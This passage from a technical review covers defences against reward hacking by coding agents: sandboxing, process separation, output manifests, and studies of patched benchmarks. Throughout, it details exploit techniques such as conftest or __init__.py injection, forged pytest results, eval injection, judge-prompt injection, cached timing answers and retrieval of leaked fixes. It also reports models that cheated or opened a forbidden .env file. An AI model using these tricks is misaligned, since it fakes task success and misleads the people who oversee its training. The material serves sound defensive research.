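In the grading container, the tests are still close to the untrusted code, and user accounts separate them only coarsely. Linux can also restrict individual processes, and *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines two mechanisms for doing this. It is designed for agents on a developer's own computer, where generated commands run next to private keys and other projects. It addresses deployment more than training, but a grader could confine submitted code in the same way.

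One mechanism, Landlock, lets a process give up access before it starts untrusted code. The process specifies which folders the code may read or write and which network ports it may use, and the kernel blocks everything else in those categories. Programs that the code starts inherit the restrictions and can't remove them. Setting this up doesn't require administrator rights, so an ordinary grading script could do it.

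The other mechanism is seccomp, which filters system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. Sandlock uses seccomp to block risky calls that Landlock doesn't cover, and lets most other calls through. This part of Sandlock is a denylist, but system calls are much easier to list than shell commands because Linux has only a few hundred and a program can't add new ones.

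Some decisions depend on details known only while the program is running, such as the address it is trying to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can refuse the call, let it continue or carry it out on the program's behalf. Wang and Zheng's general rule is to have the kernel enforce whatever they can decide in advance and use the supervisor only for the rest. If neither can enforce a restriction reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

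On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, for a total of about 6. They give about 300 milliseconds for Docker, a common container system, run without administrator rights. They measured no slowdown in Redis, a database. A grader could therefore start a new sandbox for every test instead of every attempt, adding only about 2.5 seconds per 500 tests.

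Sandlock's main weakness is that the sandboxed code shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. They also acknowledge that their memory limits are weaker than the kernel's own against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust memory. Reflection isolates its sandboxes more strongly from the host. Most of them run on gVisor, which handles system calls in a substitute kernel. Some tasks didn't work properly under gVisor, so Reflection ran those in small virtual machines with their own kernels.

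### Withdrawing access that the agent no longer needs

A program may need some access for only part of its work. In one of Wang and Zheng's examples, an agent needs the network to install packages but not to run the tests afterwards. Sandlock's supervisor can detect when the test program starts and withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng's sample policy also detects the `curl` command but only records it. They point out that a program can be renamed, so the policy relies on removing network access for protection.

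A training system could give agents a network connection during set-up only. This would shorten the time in which an agent could look for a published fix, but the agent could still download the fix along with the packages and read it after the connection is withdrawn. Installing packages from a snapshot taken before the fix was published would better prevent this.

Withdrawing write access can also fail if a process already has the file open. Linux checks a file's permissions only when a process opens it, so the process can keep using its file descriptor after the developer tightens the permissions. For example, if a sandbox makes the source folder read-only when the agent phase ends, a background process that had already opened the date parser for writing can still change it while the tests are running.

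The forwarder from the previous section avoids this because every request passes through it, but ordinary files have no forwarder. The simplest reliable method is to end every process that might hold a descriptor. Discarding the agent's whole container ends them all, so the developer doesn't have to find them.

### Checking the file instead of its name

An output specification usually lists path names, and an agent can change what a name refers to. Suppose the date parser keeps its month names in months.json, and the specification lists both files. The agent replaces months.json with a symbolic link to the grader's file of expected answers. The link is broken in the agent's sandbox because the answers aren't there.

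If the program that copies the files can read the grader's files and follows the link, it copies the expected answers into months.json. The parser is allowed to read months.json, so it can now look up every answer. The copier has become a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler, even though the agent used only names that the specification allows.

The copier has to check the file itself, since the name is correct and checking it again wouldn't help. It should open the file without following links, confirm that it is an ordinary file inside the project, and then copy from the same file descriptor. If it reopened the file by name to make the copy, a background process could replace the file after the check.

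Sandlock's supervisor has to prevent a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a value changes after it is checked but before it is used. A program passes the address it wants to contact as a location in its own memory. If the supervisor approved the address and let the call continue, another thread could change the address before the kernel read it again. The supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy, and uses it to open the connection itself. Landlock avoids a similar problem with folders. A program creates a Landlock rule from a folder it has already opened, so the rule still applies to that folder if somebody renames it.

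### A manifest for the date parser

A developer can write these decisions down as a manifest before training begins. This one is for the date-parsing bug, with the parser in a single file:

```
agent (agent phase, ordinary account)
  read:   project without graded tests, one commit of history, packages
  write:  project folder, temporary folder
  reach:  the model, a package snapshot older than the fix

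copier (between the phases)
  copy:   src/dates.py, if it is an ordinary file

candidate code (grading phase, second ordinary account)
  read:   dates.py, Python, packages
  write:  temporary folder, deleted after each test
  reach:  one pipe to the grader

grader (grading phase, its own account)
  read:   graded tests, text from the pipe
  write:  reward file
  reach:  the pipe, nothing else
```

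The "candidate code" is the submitted parser, which receives a date through the pipe and sends back text. In most real projects, pytest imports the module instead, so the module shares a process with the tests. The table shows whether the manifest stops three exploits, first with the pipe and then with the import. Both cases assume that the grader requires a result for every test.

| Exploit | Parser in its own process | Parser imported into pytest |
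|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Not possible. The agent never has the graded tests, and the candidate code can't open them. | The original files are safe, but the code **can still** change tests that pytest has loaded into memory. |
| Exiting early with code 0 | The code **can still** exit, but the missing answer counts as a failure. | The code **can still** exit, but the missing results count as failures. |
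| Patching the grader | Not possible through Python, because the grader is in another process. | **Still possible.** The code can replace the functions that record outcomes. |

In the common arrangement, the manifest protects the test files and the reward file, but not the test results before the grader records them. The code can't write a 1 to the reward file, but it may be able to make pytest report that every test passed, and the grader would then write the 1. Separate containers and accounts don't prevent this, because the forged report comes from a process whose output the grader has to rely on.

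The manifest could also be too strict. If the developers' real fix changed a second file, the copier would leave that file behind and honest attempts would fail. For its terminal tasks, Reflection requires the reference solution to get full reward in five out of five runs and a script that does nothing to get zero in all five. This check would reveal the problem before training began, because the reference solution would fail without the second file.

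That test wouldn't reveal a problem for an agent that fixes the bug differently, for example by moving part of the parser into a new file. The developer could let the copier take every file in src/, but then a conftest.py could be copied too. With the parser in its own process, this would do little harm because pytest doesn't run there. Even a sitecustomize.py, which Python loads, would have no more access than the parser already has. In the common arrangement, such a file would load alongside the tests, so the developer would again need a list of forbidden names.

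## What can an agent still exploit when its access is minimal?

The manifest for the date parser denies the submitted code access to the graded tests and the reward file. But the grader still has to run that code to test it, and then act on the output.

### Code that shares a process with its tests

Operating systems enforce access rules between processes, so a tighter container can't protect pytest from a parser it has imported. The parser runs in the same process as pytest and can still exit early with code 0 or return an object that compares equal to everything.

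Running the tests in a child process that the grader monitors from outside solves part of the problem. Hugging Face's *code_eval / execute.py*, adapted from code that OpenAI released with its HumanEval benchmark, works this way. The parent process gives the child an empty list, and the child runs the program and records the outcome in it. If the list is still empty at the end, the parent records "timed out", so a submission that exits early fails. But the child runs the submission together with its tests, so an object that compares equal to everything would still pass.

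Pynguin, a tool that generates tests for Python programs, has a similar limitation. *Real-World Fault Detection for C-Extended Python Projects with Automated Unit Test Generation* (2026) describes how it can run tests in a subprocess, which is useful for projects with C code because a bug there can crash the whole Python process. The component that collects the assertion results also runs in the subprocess. This works for code with ordinary bugs, but code written to cheat could change the results before they leave the subprocess.

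Another approach is to disable dangerous functions before the submission runs. All Hands AI documents a function that does this, `reliability_guard`, and warns that it "is NOT a security sandbox". Like pysandbox, `reliability_guard` runs in the same process as the code it guards against.

The full repair is to run the parser in its own process, as in the manifest, and make the comparison in the grader's. Each test case then works like this:

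1. The grader starts a new child process under the account for submitted code.
2. It sends the child an input, such as "3 March 2026", without the expected answer.
3. A small wrapper in the child calls the parser and sends back plain text, such as "2026-03-03".
4. The grader reads a limited amount of text, stops at a deadline and ends the child.
5. It checks that the text is a date and compares it with the expected answer.
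6. If the text is missing, late or malformed, the case fails.

The agent's code controls everything in the child process, including the wrapper, so it can send back any text. This does no harm, because the text is only an answer to one question, and the code still has to get the date right. In the Hugging Face design, by contrast, the child reports whether it passed, which it can fake without computing the answer. The repaired design also keeps the expected answer out of the child's memory, where o3's code found it in METR's graphics-chip example.

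The format of the reply matters too. Text formats such as JSON can't carry an object's methods, but Python's multiprocessing module normally sends objects as pickles, and loading a pickle can run functions that the sender chose. Loading a pickled reply in the grader would let the agent run code inside the protected process. The grader should also check types before comparing values, because Python treats `True` and `1` as equal.

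*Signed RL Environments* grades hidden tests this way. Each case runs in a child process that returns only its own answer, inside the restricted directory described earlier, which the paper calls a jail. A probe checked the jail by taking the place of the agent's code and reading every file it could. It read 7,011 files and found no expected answers. PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, offers a stricter version. Its sandboxed interpreter can't perform input or output itself, so it sends each request through a pipe to a trusted process, which decides whether to allow it.

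A missing result also has to count as a failure at every later stage. Wang and colleagues found that the grader for MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, catches any error raised during scoring and returns an empty score, which later code doesn't treat as a failure. An agent can therefore avoid failing by submitting a file with the right layout that crashes the scoring function. In FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long coding tasks, the agent could write a winning reward file before grading began, and that file supplied the score if the grading script stopped early.

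The repair is easiest when a test consists of an input and an expected output. A developer would have to rewrite tests that pass complicated objects around or replace parts of the program with stand-ins, as tests in real projects often do. *Multi-step SWE* avoids the problem by testing programs only through public interfaces, such as command lines, network protocols and file formats.

### How copied files defeated a fresh container

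An isolated grader still depends on the files it receives. Zeng and colleagues built a system that strengthens graders automatically, in which one model repeatedly attacks a grader and another repairs it. Before the first attack, the system moves grading into a fresh container. It runs the reference solution, records which files change, and uses that list to write the output specification. The first specification is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory.

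One task, taken from SWE-bench, is to fix a calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The system copied the whole application folder, including the tests, into the fresh container. An agent could therefore replace the genuine tests with its own, and the system would copy them to the grader without the agent needing access to the grader's container.

The first repair cut the output specification down to the one file that contained the calculation and gave the grader its own tests. From then on, every attack had to come through that file:

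- The submitted code replaced a comparison function in NumPy, a library for numerical work, with one that did nothing. The repair gave the grader its own comparison function.
- The code then searched back through the functions that had called it, found the new comparison function and overwrote it. The repair wrote the comparisons directly into the tests.
- Later submissions made up answers for the tested cases, skipped tests or exited early. The repairs made the grader check correctness independently and require every test to run.

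Claude Opus 5 then attacked the final version three times with access to the grader's source code, and failed each time. It succeeded all three times against another version, which the system had repaired only once, after collecting a batch of attacks. That version still relied on NumPy's comparison function. Three attempts per version is a very small sample, but the results fit the sequence of attacks that Zeng and colleagues recorded.

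Narrowing the output specification stopped every attack that depended on sending extra files. The later repairs were more like additions to a denylist, since most blocked whatever the attacker had just done. Several were necessary only because the tests imported the submitted file. If a child process had run the calculation and returned the result as plain numbers, the submitted code could not have reached NumPy or the comparison function in the grader's process. It could still have returned made-up answers for cases it recognised.

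### The grader as a confused deputy

A grader makes the same mistake as Tymshare's compiler when it takes something from the agent and acts on it with its own rights.

Wang and colleagues found a clear case in AgentBench, a set of agent tasks. In its database tasks, the agent submits an answer as text. If the text starts and ends with square brackets, the grader passes it to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The developers presumably wanted to convert a written list into a Python list, but an agent can put commands between the brackets, and the grader will run them. In Wang and colleagues' example, the answer replaces the grader's comparison function, so all later answers pass as well.

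This grader needs a parser that accepts only data. Moving it to another container wouldn't help, because the answer would still have to reach it. The AgentBench grader also ran as an administrator and could control Docker on the host machine, though the tasks required neither, so a single answer could have taken over the host. Least privilege limits the damage when a grader becomes a confused deputy, though it doesn't prevent that from happening.

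Graders for software projects run the agent's instructions in less obvious ways. Besides loading pytest's settings from the project, a grader may have to compile it, which often means running a build script that the agent may have edited. *Multi-step SWE* therefore both builds and tests the submission under an unprivileged account. Wang and colleagues recommend asking "what if the agent controlled this?" about every input the grader reads.

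A language model used as a judge can be a confused deputy too. WebArena, a benchmark for web navigation, inserts the agent's answer directly into the judge's prompt, so an answer written to look like grading instructions may change the verdict. Clear markers around the answer can help, but the judge still receives the instructions and the answer as one piece of text, and no file permission can separate them. Several training systems described earlier use models to review attempts for reward hacking, and these models may have the same weakness because their input also includes text that the agent wrote.

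### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Some exploits break no access restriction because the test accepts a wrong program. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, uses a tool that searches automatically generated tests for weak assertions. One test ran a program to get its help text but checked only that the exit code was 0, so any program that ran without crashing would pass. Another checked only for an asterisk in the output. A third caught and ignored every error, including its own failed assertion.

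Zeng and colleagues saw agents exploit similar weaknesses. One grader searched a settings file for a required line, and the agent added the line as a comment, which has no effect. In another task, the agent had to write a disk health monitor, which ignored the diagnostic data and judged the disks by names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd". Both agents changed only files the task required them to change.

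Better tests are the obvious remedy, and developers can check tests by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether the tests fail. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a system for running agents within fixed limits, applied this check to the three safeguards in the system's scheduler. Listing the safeguards showed that only one had a test. Removing one safeguard made the program run forever instead of failing a test. Developers can check a grader in the same way, by breaking the reference solution in various ways and confirming that the grader rejects each broken version.

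*Multi-step SWE* includes tests that guard against similar shortcuts. One of its tasks is to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The test programs call `assert`, which stops a program with an error when a check fails. An interpreter whose `assert` never fails would run all of those programs to the end and appear to pass, so the grader also includes programs that must stop with an error.

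Hardcoded answers are harder to rule out. Hidden tests catch some of them, but Gabor and colleagues found that such tests only minimally improved detection of reward hacking, while a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases. Changing the tests at grading time often helps more. When *Multi-step SWE* uses public test suites whose answers an agent could have memorised, it adds altered versions. For example, it changes account balances in tests for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so the right answers also change.

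A task from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU programs, shows a limit of access rules. The agent had to write a faster routine for averaging a large array. Zeng and colleagues had put the grader in a separate container and measured speed from outside the submitted program's process, but the grader still had to run the agent's routine.

The first three attacks used access that the routine didn't need. One overwrote the saved correct outputs with zeros and returned zeros to match. Another read the saved outputs and returned them, and the third changed the reference program. The repairs removed that access by copying only the solution file, running the submission before the correct outputs existed, and moving the reference program to a protected location.

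The next two attacks needed no extra access. In the first, the routine returned correct answers while the grader was checking them and zeros while it was measuring speed. After the grader began checking every timed answer, the routine calculated the correct answer once and returned a stored copy each time, which worked because all the timed calls used the same input. Supplying a new input for each call fixed this, and the attacker failed in all three of its remaining attempts.

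*Multi-step SWE* reports the same problem with an encryption function. A version that stored its earlier outputs appeared to be 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input on every timed call.

### Misusing access that the task requires

An agent can also break the rules using access it needs for its work. In one task from *Signed RL Environments*, the key a billing service uses to identify itself has leaked. The agent has to create a new key, switch every program that uses the old key to the new one, and then revoke the old key. The instructions forbid it to open two locations that hold other services' secrets. One is a .env file in the project folder, which the agent's account can read.

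Under a rule called "Effects, not words", the grader checks what a command did and ignores how the agent wrote it. Whenever a program opens a forbidden file, the kernel reports it, and a process that the agent can't reach signs the report so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The agent's reward is zero if it opens the file at all, even if it splits the file's name into two strings or opens the file from inside another program.

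Three Claude models attempted the task eight times each and opened .env in 11 of the 24 episodes. In the recorded cases, the agent was searching the whole project for the old key, often as a last check that no copies remained. The search command didn't name .env, but it opened every file in the project. Some agents removed .env from the search results after the search had opened it, apparently because they took the instruction not to open the file to mean only that they shouldn't show its contents.

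A second version of the task repeated the rule in a paragraph just before the final check. The paragraph listed the files the agent could search and stated that searching .env was unacceptable even if the results were filtered. No agent opened .env in this version.

| Model | Opened .env, original task | Opened .env, rule repeated | Full reward, original task | Full reward, rule repeated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
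| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All three | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The difference is too large to attribute to chance for the three models together and for Haiku alone, but not for Sonnet or Opus alone. The experiment can't show whether the reminder's timing or its explanation of filtering caused the difference. It also covers only one task, and the models weren't being trained during it.

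An access rule could have prevented these violations, because the agent didn't need .env. The environment deliberately leaves the file readable so that it can record forbidden actions instead of blocking them. Other parts of the task are harder to enforce with access rules. The agent must be able to revoke the old key, but revoking it too early cuts off any program that still depends on it. The agent also has to move the new key without displaying it. Two of Opus's three failures on the original task came from a script that displayed a key. The only failure with the repeated rule was Haiku's, which also involved displaying a key.

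A developer could limit the right to revoke keys, for example with an intermediary that refuses to revoke the old key while any program still uses it. But somebody would have to anticipate the problem first, as with a denylist. Checks on effects have the same limitation. The grader looks for leaked secrets in several encodings, but a scripted cheat that stored the new key backwards got full reward until the developers extended the check, and an encrypted copy would still pass. A list of forbidden effects is still much harder to evade than a list of forbidden commands.

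All of these defences depend on the sandbox's isolation, which can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to understand how a benchmark's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

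## What happens when both defences are measured on the same environments?

The cases so far show that both defences can fail, but not how often each one does. To find that out, researchers have to attack the same tasks under different defences. Several studies come close to this, though mostly while investigating other questions.

### Patching ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used their automated auditor to find 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, then sorted the flaws into eight classes. About half of the classes are access problems, and fixing the rest requires a better grader.

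| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment or a process | Restrict access |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Restrict access |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs the agent's text as code | Parse the text as data |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions to a judge model | Separate the answer from the instructions, as far as possible |
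| Weak string matching | A loose comparison accepts wrong answers | Write stricter tests |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips checks or treats an error as a success | Correct the scoring code |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts results that the agent's code could have written | Restrict access |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task doesn't require | Restrict access |

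Isolation failures were less common than some other flaws, but a single one could often expose every task in a benchmark. The main exploits for six of the ten benchmarks relied on isolation failures, on trusting untrusted output, or both.

Wang and colleagues then gave each working exploit to a coding agent, which patched the benchmark, and had the auditor attack the patched version. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but the auditor usually found new ones. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

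| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before the patch | Tasks exploited after it | How the new exploit worked |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6.4% | One answer listed every number from 0 to 999 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 100% | 7.9% | The agent waited a few turns, then declared the task impossible |
| AgentBench | 33.2% | 15.0% | Fake system programs in a sandbox where some checks still ran |
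| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23.4% | A conftest.py in a subfolder, or a fake Python program |
| NetArena (network tasks) | 99.4% | 69.3% | A changed function in a library that the grader also used |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80.0% | Code in an ordinary project file that Python loads |
| SkillsBench | 89.8% | 89.8% | Fake test programs, padded to get past a size limit |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 94.6% | A fake copy of the shell that ran the tests |
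| MLE-bench | 98.7% | 98.7% | Answers copied from public data |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | A reward file written before grading |

The patch for SWE-bench Verified was largely a denylist. It rejected any submission that created or changed `conftest.py`, `sitecustomize.py`, `pytest.ini` or several similar files. The auditor's new exploit used two files that weren't on the list. It put its code in an ordinary new file and imported it from the project's `__init__.py`, which Python runs when it loads the package. The code printed a forged "passed" line for each test and ended the process before the real tests could run.

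The SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious copies of programs such as pytest, but only if they were smaller than 4 kilobytes, to avoid removing large legitimate files. The auditor got past this limit by padding its fake programs with comments.

The SWE-bench Pro patch restricted access more. It moved the program that reads the test results to the host machine, made the grader's working folder read-only and cut off the network. Wang and colleagues credit these changes for the difference in exploit success rates between SWE-bench Verified (80%) and SWE-bench Pro (23%). But this comparison overstates the restrictions' effect, because the new exploits worked only on Python projects. These make up 266 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, and the exploits succeeded on 171 of them, or 64%. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, so it's fairer to compare its 80% with 64%. The restrictions didn't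 help more because pytest still loaded the agent's code in the container, and the host still accepted what pytest printed.

MLE-bench shows how removing one route to an answer can leave another open. Its patch took the private answers out of the agent's container but left the network on, because some agents needed it to reach a language model. The test data came from public Kaggle competitions, so the auditor downloaded the original data, matched its rows to the test set and copied the answers.

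Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a patch holds is whether the grader reads data produced by a different user account, process or container from the agent's. That fits most of the table, though they drew it from these ten results and didn't test it on others. MLE-bench is an exception, since the auditor still exploited nearly every task after this separation was added. The FrontierSWE result is less certain because the real container images were unavailable, and with the substitutes some grading scripts stopped before the patch could delete the false reward. However, they report that the exploit also worked where the patch did run.

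Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks whose patches had held up best. Over three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and by the end the auditor could find no working exploit on WebArena or OSWorld. They didn't run the repeated repairs on the other six benchmarks, so we can't tell from their results whether enough patches would have made up for poor isolation.

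### Separation and repair, together and apart

Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, strengthen the graders of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and then had three stronger models attack them. They tested each task in three states:

- **Original:** The agent and the grader share a container.
- **Separated:** The grader runs in a fresh container and receives only the files in the output specification, which is still broad.
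- **Repaired:** The separated version has also gone through up to 15 rounds of attack and repair.

The attackers made three attempts at each task under each of three conditions. In the first, they had only the task and an instruction to cheat. In the second, they also had descriptions of eight published exploits. In the third, they could read the grader's source code, but had no descriptions. A judge model checked that each success was an exploit and not an honest solution. The same models also tried to solve the tasks honestly, and the share of these attempts that passed is the benign solve rate.

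The table shows these rates for the original, separated and repaired versions, in that order. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| Model | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the grader's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 3.9 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 18.3 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 |
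| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 3.3 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 |

All eight published exploits depend on something the agent leaves behind in the grader's container, such as a fake shell or a background process that replaces the test script. Separation removes the agent's access to that container, so Opus 5's success rate with these exploits fell from 95.4% to 18.3% before Luna repaired anything. After separation, all three attackers did worse with descriptions of the exploits than without them, probably because they spent their attempts on exploits that could no longer work.

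Separation achieved little against attackers that could read the grader. Opus 5's success rate fell by only about three points, and Sol's rose. An attacker with the source can look for a wrong answer that the tests accept, or for a useful file that the output specification lets through. The repairs lowered Opus 5's rate only to 63.1%. Over three attempts, Opus 5 exploited 71.6% of the repaired tasks at least once.

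It's hard to say which of these conditions is most like training. Agents in training usually can't read the hidden tests, so 63.1% probably overstates the risk from a single attempt. But agents learn a little about the grader from every reward, and a training run can include millions of attempts, so the 12.1% for attacks without hints may understate the risk. Zeng and colleagues also chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the original rates are higher than they would be for a random sample of tasks.

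The researchers also had Luna repair the graders without separating them first. Together with the main results, this shows what each measure does alone. The table gives the results for Opus 5.

| Defence | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the grader's source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Repairs only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
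| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separation and one repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Separation and repairs, with a fixed output specification | 93.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| Separation and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Published exploits still worked in 82.0% of attempts after up to 15 rounds of repairs without separation. This suggests that repeated repairs don't make up for a shared container, at least with a repairer as skilled as Luna. Without hints, repairs alone and separation alone worked about equally well, and combining them worked much better, so the two measures seem to stop different exploits.

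The "repairs only" row is not a measurement of denylists, because Luna could change almost anything about the environment. A repair might forbid a particular trick, but it might also strengthen a test or tighten a file's permissions. After separation, Luna could also shorten the output specification, which determines which files reach the grader, and that is capability restriction. When Luna could not change the specification, the success rate with the grader's source fell only to 86.6%, instead of 63.1%. So roughly 70% of the improvement from repairs depended on Luna's ability to change it.

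For the "one repair" row, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and had Luna fix them all at once. This stopped fewer attacks than repeated repair, which makes sense because an attacker can't look for holes in a repair that doesn't exist yet. But repeated repair used more computing, at about $1.45 per task compared with $0.24, which may explain part of the difference. It also had diminishing returns, with 19 points of its 33-point improvement against attacks with the grader's source coming in the first two rounds.

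A repairer can always lower the attack success rate by making a task harder to pass, so the benign solve rate matters as much as the attack figures. On Terminal-Bench, the benign solve rate stayed within about two percentage points of its original level for all three models. This depended on requiring a reviewer model to approve each repair, known good solutions to keep passing, and a fresh agent to solve the task honestly. When the researchers removed these checks, the success rate of attacks with the grader's source fell slightly, to 57.5%, but Opus 5's benign solve rate dropped to 71.2%.

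The results were less favourable on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks that resembles training data more closely. Across 155 tasks, Opus 5's success rate with the grader's source fell from 98.9% to 95.1% after separation and to 74.2% after repairs. Gemini's benign solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

On 53 KernelBench tasks, separation cut Opus 5's attack success rate without hints from 93.1% to 3.1%, but attacks with the source still succeeded 81.1% of the time after repairs. In the array-averaging task from the previous section, the repaired grader withstood the weaker model's last three attacks, but Opus 5 later beat it by moving the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't measure it.

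### Models that nobody told to cheat

Wang and colleagues' auditor and Zeng and colleagues' attackers were trying to cheat, so their results don't show how a defence would affect an agent that is just trying to finish its task.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on ordinary multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The prompts didn't mention cheating or monitoring. As is common practice, the standard environment left scoring scripts and files about the task within the agent's reach. Two Claude 4.5 models never used an exploit there, while OpenAI's o3 used one in 11.8% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had much less reinforcement learning, used one in 0.6%.

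Thaman then tested four defences, alone and together:

| Defence | What changes | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---:|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names or hidden codes differ in every run | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader checks that the agent did each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the inputs it needs and can write only to an output and a scratch folder | 4.1% |
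| Hardened boundaries | The grader's files are protected, and it rejects badly formed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

The models completed 83.2% of the tasks without the defences and 82.8% with all four, so the defences don't seem to have hindered honest work. If each defence removed its share of the exploits independently, the exploit rate with all four would be about 1.3%. The actual rate was 0.8%, a little lower, which again suggests that the defences mostly stop different exploits.

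Reduced file access is capability restriction, and hardened boundaries are partly so. The other two are improved checks. None of the four is a denylist of commands, so the experiment can't show how a denylist would have compared. But it does show that restricting access can change what models do when they aren't looking for exploits. In one log-searching task, o3 noticed a folder of grading data and copied the answers from it. When the folder was absent, o3 searched the log as intended.

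Some of the reduction is automatic, since a model can't read a folder that isn't there. The low rates also may not fully extend to harder work. Thaman made versions of the tasks that were harder to solve honestly but kept the same exploits. All 13 models cheated more often on these, including the two that had never cheated before. Reinforcement learning is most useful on tasks that a model only sometimes solves, so the harder versions may be a better guide to training.

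Solution leakage shows more clearly what happens when agents lose access. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a model audit 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting. Jain reports the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the repository's Git history in 9%.

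Some agents inferred from small clues that a fix existed. In one task from 2019, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a program for processing data. The container's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

Cursor then built a stricter set-up that replaces the repository's history with a single commit until scoring and blocks the network apart from an allowlist of package stores. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point.

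If the audit is right that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieved fixes, those successes contributed about 55 points to its original score. Yet its score fell by only 14 points without access to the fixes. Assuming the restrictions didn't affect the other tasks, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those problems itself but looked up the answers anyway. The benchmark score was therefore inflated by much less than the audit suggests. Training on the same tasks, however, would have rewarded the agent for every successful lookup, including those it didn't need.

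The restrictions also changed how much the models seemed to have improved. With both models at their maximum setting, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual by 14.8 points in the ordinary set-up and by 6.0 points in the strict one. Scores generally fell less for OpenAI's GPT models than for the newest Claude models, so newer models don't all depend equally on finding the answer.

These drops are only a rough measure of leakage. Agents without web access also lose documentation they might have used honestly, which would make the drop too large. The package stores may still offer later releases that contain the fix, which would make the drop too small. Jain calls the network restriction a "best-effort control". Cursor's copies of the tasks also predated SWE-bench's removal of later Git history, so a developer using current copies should expect less leakage through Git. The figures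 also depend on the prompt, because agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

### Comparing defences during training

All the results so far come from finished models. No published training run appears to have compared a denylist with capability restriction using the same model and tasks, with only one defence in each run. *MiMo-V2.6* and *IQuest-Q1* describe training that combined isolation with rules or instructions against known exploits, so they can't separate the two effects.

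Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) come closest to making this comparison in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 Python projects with eight kinds of loophole, such as editable tests, readable answers and objects that compare equal to everything. The main runs all started from the same model, already trained on a mixture of honest and cheating examples, and each lasted 160 steps of 256 attempts.

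A set of detectors flagged suspicious attempts that had passed. Three work much like a denylist, looking for edits to protected files, reads of data the agent doesn't need, and interference with comparisons or exit codes. A fourth reruns the agent's code in a clean sandbox without the extra files. Lu and colleagues used the same detectors in several runs but varied what happened after a flag. In the repair run, the attempt kept its reward and another model fixed the environment. Most fixes restricted access, for example by running the tests in a separate process, making them read-only, or moving the answers out of the project.

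| Response to a flag | Exploits during training | New tasks solved honestly within eight tries |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 36.90% | 21.7% |
| Stop using the task | 44.62% | 21.7% |
| Set the attempt's reward to zero | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave the attempt out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

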